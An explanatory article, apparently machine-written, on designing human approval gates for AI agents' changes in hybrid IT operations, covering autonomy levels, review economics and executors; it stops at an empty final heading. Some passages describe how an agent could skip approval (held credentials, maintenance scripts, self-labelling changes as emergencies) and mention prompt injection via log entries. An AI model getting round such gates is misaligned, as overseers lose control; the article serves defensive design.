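# Human approval of changes proposed by AI agents in hybrid IT operations, and what agents learn from it

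## What AI agents do in IT operations and where people supervise them

IT operations is the work of keeping an organisation's computer systems running once people depend on them. Monitoring software measures those systems constantly and raises an alert when a measurement crosses a limit, for instance when a payment page takes too long to respond. Some alerts are false alarms, but if a service is failing or slowing down, staff open an incident. The engineer on call, who answers alerts during that shift, tries to stop the harm before looking for the cause. Operations teams therefore track both mean time to mitigate (MTTM), the average time until the harm to users stops, and mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average time until the incident is over.

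The engineer reads metrics, logs and traces to find the fault. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, describe metrics as measurements such as processor load, logs as detailed records of events, and traces as the path of a request through the services that handle it. The engineer may also have a runbook, a written procedure for diagnosing and fixing a known kind of fault. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* that runbooks become outdated as the software changes and responsibility for systems moves from one team to another.

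A change is any action that alters a running system, such as a restart, a configuration edit, a grant of access, or a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state. Changes can resolve incidents but can also cause them, since a small configuration error can spread into a wide failure. A change's blast radius is the set of systems and users that its failure would affect. A high-impact change is one whose failure would be costly, widespread or hard to undo. Organisations keep change records partly for such cases, to document a change's purpose, its approval and who is responsible for it.

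### What an agent adds to a script

Automation in IT operations is much older than language models. AWS's *Run an automation step by step* describes the conventional kind, in which an operator picks a runbook, a set of steps written in advance for software to execute. In manual mode, the operator presses a button to start each step. Swapnil Haria, an engineer interviewed in Google's *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, begins his explanation of agents with fixed algorithms of this sort, which a person could work through with pen and paper.

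The research firm Gartner introduced the term AIOps in 2016 for the use of machine learning on operational data. Earlier AIOps methods made some progress in detection and diagnosis. For repair, Zhang and colleagues found that they mostly just sorted incidents or recommended a solution, which a person still had to carry out.

An agent is software built on a language model that chooses and uses tools over several steps to reach a goal. Bilal and colleagues give the example of a service that slows down after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes and who owns the service, runs a few queries to distinguish between possible causes, and proposes a remedy, perhaps switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. It chooses each query based on what the last one returned. Microsoft, which sells an operations agent for its Azure cloud, presents this adaptability as the advantage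 over scripts, because the same symptom may lead to a restart in one case and to extra capacity in another.

An agent's freedom to choose its next step also makes it hard to supervise. An engineer can read a script line by line before it runs, and her approval then covers every later run. Nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, so there is no equivalent text to approve. People can set an outer limit in advance, but the limit is often wide. Microsoft's agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, except deletions and commands that touch stored credentials. Within that limit, somebody has to judge each proposal as it comes or decide that it needs no review. *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser's account of Google's practice, acknowledges that such systems are "not always deterministic" and concludes that work classic automation already does well does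 not need an agent.

In the published evidence, agents change less than product pages suggest. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 operational systems with direct evaluations. Eight only read data. Five could propose changes or carry out limited ones, and four of those five had been tried only in controlled settings. None of the evaluations followed a change through proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. The survey misses systems that companies run without publishing about them, and companies' own accounts describe agents doing more. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that the company's AI Operator has run across thousands of incidents. It carries out fixes alone for minor incidents and needs an engineer's acceptance for critical operations. This is Google's account of its own system, running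 on infrastructure that Google largely built.

### Two meanings of "hybrid"

A hybrid estate is a set of IT systems that an organisation runs across its own data centres and one or more public clouds, which are computing facilities rented from companies such as Amazon or Microsoft. United Airlines, a customer quoted by Amazon Web Services (AWS), has about 38,000 monitoring programs across such an estate and more than 500 separate AWS accounts. "Hybrid" can also describe work shared between people and software, such as human approval of an agent's changes. The two meanings are independent, so a company that runs everything in one cloud can still require human approval for every change.

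Vendors tend to promise both AI agents and human oversight in their product announcements. When HPE (2025) introduced GreenLake Intelligence in June 2025, it described agents working across storage, networks and computing in a customer's data centres and clouds, with "human in the loop oversight" in its OpsRamp operations software. HPE did not specify who would approve what. Many of the features were due later that year, so the announcement is better evidence of what vendors want to sell than of how the oversight works.

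A hybrid estate is harder to supervise partly because its systems differ in whether changes can be tested beforehand or undone afterward. A dry run shows what a change would do without making it, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that every system open to Google's agents must support one. Google can impose that rule on its own tools, but a company with an old database, a bought-in storage appliance and two clouds depends on what each supplier built. Support for rollback also varies. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* recommends procedures that return software to a known good state, but also allows for failed changes that cannot be rolled back. A restart cannot be rolled back because the work it interrupted has already stopped.

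Identity is another problem, because different teams manage an agent's permissions in several places. Microsoft lets its agent investigate systems in Amazon's and Google's clouds through connections that may each use a different identity, and each cloud's own access rules determine what that identity can reach. A data centre usually adds a company directory, and often separate accounts inside each database.

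Agents also need to know which systems exist. AWS says its operations agent (called DevOps Agent until 2026, now Ops Agent) automatically maps a customer's applications and the dependencies between them, including in other clouds and on the customer's premises. The agent's access limits how complete this map can be. For example, according to an entry of 26 August 2026 in AWS's *Document history*, a connection into a private network admits traffic on only one port unless somebody lists others at the start, and it drops the rest without a descriptive error. Dependencies that cross from cloud to data centre are especially easy to miss. Traces should reveal them, but Bilal and colleagues note that systems record only a sample of requests and that the trail can break between services. A reviewer, the person who approves, modifies or rejects a proposed change, may therefore be shown a blast radius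 that is too small, without any warning on the screen.

### Where a person can step in

The most familiar arrangement is for a person to approve each action. In Review mode, Microsoft's agent reports what it found and proposes an action, and an administrator selects Approve or Deny. AWS documented a similar feature on 25 August 2026. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a hands-on test from the same month, found that every operation that changed anything needed approval each time, and that the agent then ran with permission for only the approved operations.

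However, "each action" can cover less than it seems to, because Microsoft's two buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email or query an outside data source without approval, and customers who want a check on those actions must add it themselves. A command that an agent sends through some other tool to a machine in the customer's data centre would presumably run without approval too. This is a large gap in a hybrid estate, and a customer who has switched on Review mode could easily overlook it.

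A reviewer can instead approve a plan, a series of actions judged together. This shows her the purpose of the actions, which ten separate, harmless-looking requests might hide. But the system keeps changing after she approves the plan, and by the fourth step the conditions she relied on may no longer hold. AWS's mitigation plans, added to its documentation on 2 December 2026, are a compromise. An operator runs a plan one stage at a time, completes some steps by hand, and can stop or roll back. By contrast, AWS demonstrates a pipeline for code repairs that relies on a single human approval. The operations agent passes its findings to a coding agent, which writes the fix and submits it for review. Once a person approves the fix, the pipeline releases it into use.

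People can also supervise agents by watching them work, with the power to interrupt. Google's engineers can comment on each step of AI Operator's investigation while it is running. For emergencies, they have what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a "Red Button", which pauses all agent actions in progress, blocks new ones, or withdraws permission to act alone across the whole company. Since 31 August 2026, AWS has documented a way to send messages to a running investigation, but this gives people less control because the messages wait in a queue until the agent reaches a gap between reasoning steps. With either method, the person watching must notice the problem before the action finishes, which is plausible when traffic shifts gradually over an hour but makes watching close to useless when a command completes in two seconds.

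The remaining option is to let the agent act and review its actions afterwards. Microsoft calls this Autonomous mode and recommends it for test systems and trusted recurring tasks. Review can improve later actions but comes too late to prevent a mistake, so this mode suits changes where a mistake would do little harm. Customers may end up using it by accident, because Microsoft lists Review as the agent's general default but Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which set what the agent does when an alert arrives. Microsoft also separates approval, which determines whether the agent must ask before acting, from permission, which determines whether it can access the system at all. If a company grants broad permissions and relies on approval to limit the agent, little restrains it when approval is off.

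Few organisations need to supervise an agent the same way for everything, because it can have different levels of autonomy for different kinds of change. Google and Microsoft both describe such levels, usually called autonomy levels, ranging from supervised to independent work.

### A restart during business hours

Microsoft explains its agent with an example in which an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use on a cloud application. The agent finds that memory use is at 94% and rising and that there was no recent release. It draws on a January incident in which a restart fixed the same symptom, and proposes another restart. An engineer approves, memory use falls to 42%, and the incident closes. The example leaves out almost everything that makes approval hard, because it involves one system in one cloud in the middle of the night, and the diagnosis is right.

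Suppose a retailer runs its payment service in a public cloud and keeps orders and customer accounts in a database in its own data centre. At 10:52 on a Tuesday, an alert shows that payments are taking four seconds instead of the usual half a second. The agent starts investigating without being asked. The payment software has not changed since Friday. Traces show requests leaving the cloud for the data centre and waiting there, but the data centre records no traces of its own, so the agent cannot follow them further. The database's status shows that nearly all its connections are in use. According to a note from an incident in March, a restart cleared the same condition.

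At 11:01 the agent proposes to restart the database. The proposal includes the evidence, the affected system (the payment service), and an estimate of two minutes of downtime. It offers no rollback, and no dry run because the database doesn't support one for restarts. It also leaves out the warehouse's dispatch system, which uses the same database, because nobody entered that link in the inventory.

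The proposal now waits at an approval gate, a control outside the agent that blocks a proposed change until an authorised person decides on it. The reviewer is the database engineer on call. She could reject the restart or modify it, either by closing idle connections instead or by delaying the restart until the shops shut. Payments are slow but still going through, and a restart would stop them for a while, which is a good reason to wait. But four seconds may already be long enough for customers to give up, and the March note gives some support for restarting. If the company had relied on watching and interrupting the agent, she would have had a moment at most to object. If it had relied on review afterwards, she would have learned of the restart from the failed payments.

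If she approves at 11:04, the gate releases that one operation, and the agent carries it out under its own identity, not hers. Payments fail for two minutes and then go back to taking half a second.

The next step after the restart is verification, and it is easy to do too little of it. Google's AI Operator waits for a set period after a fix and treats the incident as finished if the alert clears. The restart passes that test. A verified outcome, meaning a check on whether the change fixed the fault and caused no harm, would take longer to establish. The dispatch system has not reconnected, which is discovered when someone in the warehouse phones at 11:20. And if a faulty program is holding database connections open, the database will run out of them again by mid-afternoon, because the restart cleared the connections without fixing the program.

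The last step is keeping a record. For each action, Microsoft lists the agent's identity, the exact operation, the time, the diagnosis that led to it, and the result with its verification. The list does not include the approver's name or her reasons. Reconstructing the decision later, or having the agent learn from it, would require both, along with the evidence on her screen at 11:04 and a record of the telephone call sixteen minutes later.

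## Choosing which changes need a person's approval

The database engineer who approved the restart at 11:04 had one proposal to review. An agent that responds to every alert in a large estate could send her dozens a day, most of them routine. Reviewing them all would delay simple repairs and leave her less attention for the dangerous changes. But if no changes needed approval, nobody could catch the agent's first serious mistake before it affected customers. A company therefore has to decide in advance which changes a person must approve. Most large companies already have a scheme for deciding this about changes that people propose.

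### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL is the best-known guidance on IT service management, the practice of running an organisation's IT as a set of services with agreed procedures. It divides changes into three types. A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood kind of change that the organisation approves in advance, such as replacing a failed disk in a storage system that keeps spare copies of its data. Staff follow the written procedure without asking again. A normal change must be assessed, scheduled and authorised each time. A team leader may be able to authorise a small configuration edit, while a move to a new database may go to a committee of senior staff, the change advisory board. An emergency change can't wait for that process, usually because it would end an incident or close a security hole. It still needs authorisation, but from fewer people, and staff may finish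 some of the testing and paperwork afterwards.

This scheme doesn't fit an agent's proposals well. When a company approves a standard change, it approves a procedure and assumes that a competent person will decide when to use it. An agent makes that decision itself. Restarting one of the retailer's web servers might qualify as a standard change, but an agent that has misread the cause of a slowdown could restart all twelve in a row without breaking any rule. Advance approval for an agent therefore has to specify which machines the procedure may be used on, for which symptoms, and how many times an hour. A proposal outside those limits is a normal change, and a person should assess it.

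The emergency type is easier to abuse. Alerts start much of an agent's work, so nearly everything it proposes could pass as urgent, and the lighter emergency route would soon become the usual one. A person might reasonably treat payments that take four seconds as an emergency, but not high memory use on an internal reporting tool. Whoever is running the incident, or a fixed rule outside the agent, should determine which changes are emergencies, because an agent that can label its own changes this way can choose how much scrutiny it gets.

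### Sorting by what could go wrong

The three types describe how an organisation handles a change once it knows the risk, but they give little help in working out that risk. To do that, the organisation first needs to decide what counts as one kind of change. "Restart" is too broad, since restarting one of twelve web servers carries a very different risk from restarting the only order database. A workable category is one action on one kind of target within stated limits, such as "add up to three servers to the payment service".

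It makes sense to assess the blast radius of each such unit first, because people usually know more about what depends on a system than about how often an agent will be wrong. Someone lists the services and users that a failure would affect. If the list is incomplete, or the system produces no traces to confirm it, the company should record the blast radius as unknown and treat it as large.

Next, a company should consider how reversible a change is. That depends on how long the reversal takes and what harm would remain after it, as well as whether a rollback command exists. An administrator can withdraw a mistaken grant of access to the payroll system in seconds, but the employee will still know any salaries he has read. Adding a server is easy to reverse, and the only loss is an hour's rental.

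A company can estimate the likelihood of error from the agent's record with this particular action, but a new agent has no record. Published research offers limited help, because so few of the evaluations that Bilal and colleagues found cover agents that change anything. Until a company has its own record, it should assume that errors are fairly common, and more common where the agent is working from partial evidence, as it was when its traces stopped at the edge of the retailer's data centre.

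Time pressure makes waiting for a reviewer more harmful, but it doesn't make the change safer. When a delay would do real harm, a company can sometimes split the response in two. The retailer might let the agent close idle database connections immediately, up to a limit, and still require approval for the restart. If closing connections helps, even for half an hour, the engineer has time to consider whether to approve the restart.

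Finally, the same action can be safe at one time and dangerous at another. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means removing one group of machines from the load balancer so that traffic goes elsewhere. This is low-risk under normal conditions but may be high-risk during a regional peak, presumably because the other machines have little spare capacity. A company can write down answers to the earlier questions in advance, but this one depends on current conditions, so a person or a system has to check them just before the change.

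For approval decisions, it is safer to start with a few firm rules than to turn such answers into scores and add them up, as many risk schemes do. In a sum, a low likelihood of error can cancel out a permanent loss across the whole company. If a change is hard to undo and its blast radius is wide or unknown, a person approves it every time. If it is small and quickly reversible, and the agent has a good record with it, the company can approve it in advance, within limits. Some actions, such as deleting backups, an agent probably shouldn't have permission to take at all. The remaining changes need a closer comparison of costs.

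At least one commercial product sorts problems by complexity instead. Help Net Security's *ControlUp’s Pulse AI Resolve diagnoses and fixes IT issues within admin-defined controls* (2026) describes a four-tier product from ControlUp, which sells software for managing employees' computers. The software first applies approved fixes to problems it recognises, then tries a library of more than 400 actions, then uses an agent to reason through the problem, and finally hands it to a person. Complexity probably makes errors more likely, but it is a poor guide to the damage an error would do. A simple edit to a company-wide password policy can lock everyone out, while a baffling fault on one laptop affects one employee. ControlUp's customers can take potential damage into account themselves by allowing automatic fixes for routine problems and requiring approval for system-level changes.

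### Google's five levels

Once a company has sorted its changes, it needs a way to record what the agent may do with each. Google uses five autonomy levels. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define them by dividing operations work into five functions and stating who performs each function at each level.

| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval | Carrying out the change | Directing a multi-step response |
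|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

(Google's own table has "Mitigate" where its text has "Approval", and the text makes monitoring a human task at L0, though the table gives it to software.)

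At L1 the agent investigates and suggests a cause, but an engineer decides what to do and does it herself. At L2 she still decides, but the agent makes the change. At L3 the agent acts without her approval, but only in specific, well-defined situations, and people often receive a notice of what it did. At L4 the agent can handle incidents that no simple runbook covers. It plans a series of actions, watches their effects, tries a different fix if the first one fails, and rolls back changes that make matters worse.

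The retailer's restart was an L2 action. For the same agent, adding servers to the payment service could be at L3, since a mistake would cost little and take minutes to reverse. Changes to the old storage appliance might be at L1 because it has no interface through which the agent could make them safely. If the agent had a single level for all its actions, either the engineer would have to approve extra servers at three in the morning or the agent could restart the database without approval. A good record with one action is also weak evidence about another, since an agent may be excellent at spotting capacity shortages and bad at diagnosing databases.

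Google's AI Operator works at two levels, L2 for "critical operations" and L3 for "minor incidents". Papapanagiotou and colleagues define neither term, and the two don't quite match, because the first describes an action and the second a problem. For example, a slow sales report is a minor incident, but the agent might try to fix it by restarting a database that also handles orders, which is a critical operation. A company that copies this division should set the level according to the action the agent proposes.

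Google's scheme also treats human approval as largely temporary. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe L2 as the result of a failed safety check or a short-lived stage while people come to trust the safeguards. That may suit Google, which controls its own tools, but L2 might reasonably be permanent for an action that no one can rehearse or reverse.

A level is also only as precise as the permissions behind it. Bilal and colleagues define each level by the tools the agent may use to read data, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass. They also separate the ability to draft a change from the ability to apply it. With these definitions, an engineer can configure "L2 for database restarts" and an auditor can check it. The agent may read the database's status and draft a restart, but the restart command works only after approval. The definition is the researchers'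 own proposal, and they say they don't count such proposals as evidence.

### When a review is worth its cost

For the changes in the middle, a company can compare the harm that a review prevents with what the review costs. Review pays when

p × c × L > cost of the reviewer's time + cost of delay + cost of wrongly rejected good changes

Here p is the chance that the proposal is bad, and L is the loss if a bad change goes ahead. The catch rate, c, is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops. The left side is therefore the average loss that one review avoids.

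Suppose that 2% of an agent's proposals are bad and the reviewer catches half of them. She spends ten minutes on each proposal, which costs $20. The fault continues for 25 minutes while the proposal waits and she reads it, which costs another $25 at a dollar a minute. She sometimes rejects a good change, and the extra work averages $10 per review. Each review therefore costs $55. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the value of a review depends on L, the loss from a bad change. If L is $500, a review saves an average of 2% × 50% × $500 = $5, which is less than it costs. If L is $200,000, it saves an average of $2,000. Reviews break even when L is $5,500.

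A low catch rate can make review not worth its cost. With a possible loss of $10,000, a reviewer who catches half of the bad proposals saves an average of $100 per review, which is more than the $55 a review costs. If she catches only a fifth, she saves $40, which is less than the cost. Asking her to review more changes may lower her catch rate, because she has less time for each and gets used to approving them. The rate also depends on what she can see. The retailer's engineer couldn't tell from her screen that the warehouse used the same database, so her chance of catching that fault was close to zero, however careful she was. A company that has never measured its catch rate should be wary of assuming 50%.

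Delay can matter even more. Suppose that slow payments cost the retailer $300 a minute in lost sales. Waiting 25 minutes then costs $7,500, so a review that saves $2,000 is no longer worthwhile, even though the restart is as dangerous as before. A faster review would still be worthwhile if the whole wait were under about six and a half minutes, after allowing $30 for the reviewer's time and wrongly rejected changes. Keeping a second engineer on call may therefore cost the retailer less than either a slow review or no review.

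Automatic checks also raise the break-even loss. If a dry run stops four out of five bad proposals before the reviewer sees them, only about 0.4% of the proposals she sees are bad, and the break-even loss rises fivefold, to about $27,500. It probably rises further, because a dry run removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones, which she is less likely to catch.

Nobody knows the exact values of p, c and L, but a company can often apply this rule without them. Suppose it is confident only that between 1% and 5% of proposals are bad and that its reviewers catch between 20% and 60% of the bad ones. At $55 a review, the break-even loss is then between roughly $1,800 and $27,500. Changes that could do less than $1,800 of damage can go ahead without review, and those that could do more than $27,500 should wait for a person. Better estimates are worth the trouble only for the changes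 in between.

The rule has two more serious weaknesses. It uses averages, which are a bad guide to a loss that the company could not survive, so the firm rules about irreversible changes should come first. It also shows only whether a review is better than no review. In the $200,000 example, the reviewer misses half of the bad proposals, so an average loss of $2,000 per change remains after review. If the change is worth less than that, the agent shouldn't propose it.

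### Failure rates for changes to accounts and access

Real figures for p would help, and the largest published set of agent actions in everyday IT work seems at first to supply them. Fixify (2026) analysed 17,929 plans that agents drew up at more than 40 companies from March to June 2026. The plans contained 147,351 actions, and the agents ran 52,689 "skills", or routines for particular tasks such as resetting a password. Fixify sells the automation it studied, and all the companies were its customers. Most of the work came from help desks, so the data covers employees' requests more than failing servers. About 84% of the system changes went through an identity provider, the software that holds an organisation's user accounts and controls what each can open.

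*AI agents now handle one-third of IT actions*, the consultancy Okoone's account of this study, reports that identity-related changes failed three to nine times as often as changes to hardware and connectivity. It does not define the categories or what counts as a failure, and the claim does not appear in Fixify's announcement. Okoone's account is also unreliable in places. It reports that people approved 23% of proposals at the start of the study and 41% at the end, but Techstrong IT, a trade publication, gives these figures as the shares of actions that AI carried out. Techstrong IT's version fits better with Fixify's statement that agents handled one in three actions overall.

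Techstrong IT also reports that 9.6% of runs across all skills ended in a recorded failure. The rate was 13.5% for identity and access management and 18.5% for onboarding and offboarding (setting up new employees and removing those who leave). If these are the identity-related changes that Okoone means, hardware and connectivity changes must have failed between 1.5% and 6% of the time. That is believable, but the comparison may not be fair, because Fixify found that analysts stayed closely involved in hardware work, so the agents may have received only the easy parts.

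None of these rates is a value for p, because a recorded failure is different from a bad proposal. In 48% of failures, the user, group or account was not where the agent expected to find it. Sometimes somebody had already made the change, so the failure did no harm. Giving the wrong person access to payroll, however, would presumably count as a success, since the skill ran without an error. If the agent can't find a former employee's account during offboarding and stops there, the failure is itself dangerous because the account stays open.

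Fixify concludes that about three in four failures are "data problems, not AI problems". It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, which places the fault in its customers' records. Its figure seems to combine the missing targets with another 29.3% of failures that Techstrong IT lists as invalid input. An out-of-date directory can cause invalid input, but so can an agent that fills in a field incorrectly. A careful agent would also check that an account exists before proposing to change it.

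Still, poor identity records are a problem, and they were one before agents arrived. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, and HID, which sells identity products, surveyed 500 IT and security decision-makers in five countries. SecurityInfoWatch's *FIDO Alliance, HID Report Finds Gap Between Enterprise Confidence and Identity Security* reports that 94% were confident their organisation could remove a leaver's access within 24 hours, yet 35% had seen delays or failures in doing so in the previous two years.

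Rejection rates are no better a measure of p. Fixify's analysts rejected 23% of proposed actions over the whole period, and the monthly rate fell from 27% to 16%. But reviewers reject some good proposals and approve some bad ones. Also, by Okoone's breakdown, about 60% of what the agents did was messages, comments, instructions to analysts and waiting, which are hardly changes.

Identity changes therefore need review more because of how much could be lost than because of Fixify's failure rates. A mistaken grant of access can expose data permanently and may produce no alert. The choice of reviewer also matters, because an IT analyst can confirm that the account exists and the group is correct, but usually only the employee's manager or whoever is responsible for the data knows whether the employee should have access.

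### When the risk label is wrong

The labels this sorting produces go out of date. A database that served one small application when someone marked it low-risk may serve five a year later. Other labels are wrong from the start because the person who assigned them relied on an incomplete inventory. Many companies keep that inventory in a configuration management database, a record of their systems and the connections between them. Craig Mackereth of Rimini Street, a software support company, warns in IT Brew's *How automation is impacting the help desk* (2026) that automation built on a poorly maintained database of this kind can mean "doing the wrong thing faster". A wrong label is arguably worse than none, since an engineer with no label would have to think about the risk.

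The usual reply is that software can score the risk again at the moment of execution. Google does this for every action an agent proposes, considering releases in progress, open incidents, the time of day, and how much of the service's error budget is left (the unreliability its owners will tolerate over a period). If the score is too high, the action loses its L3 status and goes to a person. This is a good answer when a label has become wrong because conditions changed. It would stop the agent from draining a cell at peak time under a rule that someone wrote for a quiet night.

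A fresh score helps much less when the underlying records are wrong. A new score for the retailer's restart at 11:04 would have been just as low as the original, because it would have used the same inventory, which lacked the link to the warehouse. To find the link, the software would have had to examine the database itself. Most databases can list the programs currently connected to them, and that list would have included a connection from the warehouse's network. This check would still miss a program that connects only once a night to run the accounts.

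Scoring at execution also sends more work to people when they are busiest. Agents do much of their work during incidents, and open incidents raise Google's score. In a large outage, many actions that normally run without approval could need it from the same few engineers within minutes. A company can prepare by deciding which containment actions will stay automatic during an outage and queuing the rest by urgency.

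The original labels still need maintenance. A company can give each one an expiry date, and can withdraw advance approval from any standard change that causes an incident until someone has reviewed it again. It should also reconsider the labels whenever a system gains a new dependent. After the warehouse's 11:20 call, adding the dispatch system to the inventory corrects the blast radius for the restart, but the same link affects every other action on that database, including closing idle connections, which the agent may have permission to do by itself.

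## Building an approval step that cannot be skipped

A rule that a person must approve every restart of the order database does little good if the agent can restart it without approval. The agent might hold an administrator's password, find one in a configuration file, or start a maintenance script that restarts the database as its last step. A company has to close these routes before it designs the approval screen.

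### Why the gate sits outside the agent

The quickest way to add an approval step is to put an instruction such as "ask before restarting anything" in the agent's prompt, the instructions that the language model receives along with its task. The agent will usually comply, so the step looks reliable in a trial. But everything else in the model's input also affects what the agent does, including text from strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text, for example in a log entry, that the agent treats as an instruction. A setting in the agent's software that requires approval is more reliable than a prompt, but it covers only the tools that the software provides, and the person running the agent can often turn it off.

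To move the approval gate outside the agent, a company first has to give the agent its own identity. If the agent logs in as the engineer who started it, other systems can't distinguish its requests from hers and will let it do anything she is allowed to do. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require Google's agents to have identities that machines can distinguish from people's. Systems can then block agents from actions reserved for people, and auditors can trace each action to one agent.

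That identity should have very few permissions. Many administrators have standing credentials, which are passwords or keys that work at any hour for anything they give access to. Google forbids agents to use these and grants them access on demand instead. Under such a rule, the retailer's agent would hold no credentials that could restart the database.

A separate program, the executor, does the restarting. It accepts only actions on a fixed list, such as "restart this database", and checks that an approval exists for each request that needs one. It then obtains a credential that works only for that operation and expires within minutes. The list must not include anything like "run this script", since an agent could put any action inside the script.

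A company can test whether the approval step can be skipped by giving an engineer the agent's credentials and asking her to restart a test copy of the database without approval. She should try the cloud's command line, the database's own accounts, the system that releases new software, and any server that still runs old maintenance scripts. The data centre probably needs the most attention, because shared administrator accounts tend to remain in use there for years.

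Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) that companies will eventually want to remove people from the loop because they are "slowing down everything". For now, approval remains common. In a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals about AI in networking, reported in the same article, 60% had automation that a person triggers after a recommendation and 28.5% allowed autonomous actions. Illsley may well be right about routine changes, but a gate outside the agent is useful however often it requires a person's approval. The executor can pass a small change by rule in a second and still hold a database restart for the engineer.

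### From proposal to decision

Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* includes the full text of a small approval gate that a team can build and run on Elastic's search and monitoring software. In the example, an online shop's checkout fails because one machine holds out-of-date prices in its cache, a store of recent data kept for speed. A fixed workflow collects the last 30 minutes of error logs, has an agent analyse them, and opens a case. It then stops and asks a person whether to clear the cache on that machine. If she approves, the workflow simulates the action and counts the remaining errors. If she declines, it records her decision and takes no further action. The action and its target are written into the workflow, so the agent can't change them.

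A gate can hold an agent to its proposal only if the proposal is exact. "Fix the database connections" could cover many different actions. The proposal should name one action from the executor's list, the target, the settings, the expected effect and the step that would undo it. The company must also decide how much the reviewer may edit. If the retailer's engineer can move the restart from 11:05 to 20:00 herself, she doesn't have to send the proposal back to the agent, but the gate then has to check the edited version as if it were new. Elastic's form allows only a yes or no, with optional notes. Elastic argues that if reviewers have to type in host names, the proposal wasn't specific enough, and repeated edits to the same field would be a sign of that.

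The executor, not the agent, should perform the dry run, because an agent could test one command and propose another. If a target has no dry run, like the retailer's database, the company can rehearse the change on a copy, break it into smaller steps, or require approval from someone more senior. It shouldn't leave the dry-run field blank, because a blank looks much like a dry run that found no problems. Comparing each prediction with what later happened shows whether the dry runs are accurate enough for reviewers to rely on. They aren't if changes regularly affect systems that the dry runs didn't list.

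The reviewer also needs evidence gathered independently of the agent. The agent chose the queries and wrote the summary, so a wrong diagnosis will usually come with a persuasive case for it. The gate can run a few fixed queries for each kind of change. For a database restart, one of these should list the programs connected to the database, which would have revealed the warehouse.

Elastic's form shows the target, the expected effect, the blast radius and the number of matching errors, with a reference to the case that holds the agent's analysis. But the form appears even if the number is zero, or if the agent has concluded that the action doesn't fit the evidence. A tired reviewer may well not open the case, and would then miss that conclusion. Adding the agent's conclusion and confidence to the form would be an easy improvement.

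Next, the approval request has to go to someone who has authority over the target system and understands it. Whoever set the agent its task shouldn't be the only reviewer. A single named reviewer is accountable but may be unavailable, while a group can be slow because each member assumes that another will answer. Sending requests to the engineer on call for the target system, with a named deputy, is a reasonable compromise. Elastic lets any authorised reviewer answer, and warns that a team with more than a few paused workflows needs a list of them showing age, owner, severity and target. The routing has failed if one person approves most changes to systems she doesn't run.

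Every proposal needs a deadline because its evidence goes out of date. The pause in Elastic's workflow has no time limit by default, so a proposal could wait for days and then run when somebody clears a backlog. The example sets a 30-minute limit for the whole workflow, including the time before the reviewer sees the form. A late approval might leave too little time for the checks that follow, so a separate deadline for the decision would be safer.

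If nobody answers in time, the gate can deny the change, escalate it or let it proceed. Elastic advises never treating silence as approval, which seems right for every high-impact change. The reviewer may be silent because the fault that prompted the change has also cut off her phone. Denying the change can still be expensive. If slow payments cost the retailer $300 a minute, 15 minutes without a fix costs $4,500.

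The gate should therefore escalate early, perhaps to the deputy after three minutes and to whoever is running the incident after six, and cancel the proposal after fifteen. Only changes that the company would have approved in advance anyway should go ahead by default when nobody objects. The record should distinguish expired proposals from rejected ones, because nobody judged the expired ones. If many proposals expire, the company has too few reviewers or is sending them proposals that they don't think are worth answering.

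### From decision to record

An approval should cover one exact operation. The gate can calculate a hash of the proposal, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and attach it to the engineer's approval. The executor then hashes the operation it is about to run and compares the two fingerprints. If the agent has changed the target from the test database to the live one since approval, they won't match and the executor stops. The approval should work only once, so that a retry goes back to the gate unless the reviewer agreed to retries. If the logs ever show that an operation ran in a form nobody approved, the company should suspend the executor until it knows why.

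The system can change after an operation is proposed, even if the operation itself stays the same. Suppose a colleague had closed the idle connections at 11:03. The restart the engineer approved a minute later would have interrupted payments to fix a problem that no longer existed. To prevent this, the proposal should list the conditions it relies on, such as more than 95% of connections being in use and no backup running. The executor checks these conditions again just before it acts, and returns the proposal to the reviewer if any no longer holds.

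If these conditions include every measurement on the screen, at least one will always have changed, and the engineer will have to approve the same restart repeatedly. If they include too few, the executor will miss the change that matters. The executor should also lock the target while it works, so that nobody else starts a second change halfway through. Elastic's example has none of these safeguards, so the action runs regardless of what happened while the reviewer was deciding.

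Verification has to wait for new evidence, but immediately after the action, the example workflow counts errors from the previous five minutes. The count can include errors from before the fix and misses any that appear later. The workflow then writes the count into the case and finishes, whatever the count is. This does no harm while the action is simulated, but Elastic tells teams going into production to replace only the simulated step and keep the verification as it is.

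A better check would start when the action ends, last long enough for the fault to return, and cover everything the action could affect. If people keep reporting harm from changes the gate marked as successful, as the warehouse did at 11:20, the check is too narrow.

When verification fails, waiting for a second approval would prolong the harm. To avoid this, the reviewer can approve the rollback and its trigger, such as an error rate above 2% for three minutes, along with the change. This is only safe if the company has rehearsed the rollback. Where no rollback exists, the executor should stop and call the engineer. It shouldn't let the agent try a different fix under the first approval, because nobody has approved that fix.

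The gate and the executor should write the record, and the agent should be unable to edit it. The record should include the reviewer's name, reasons and evidence, the operation that ran, and the verified outcome. Elastic says a gate's record must show who decided, but the comments its workflow adds to the case include the reviewer's notes without the reviewer's name. Its sample message to the on-call team inserts those notes after the words "Approved by". The workflow's history may hold the name, but most people will read the case. A company can check its records by picking a change from last month and asking someone who wasn't involved to explain from the record why it went ahead.

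### Emergencies and changes in two places

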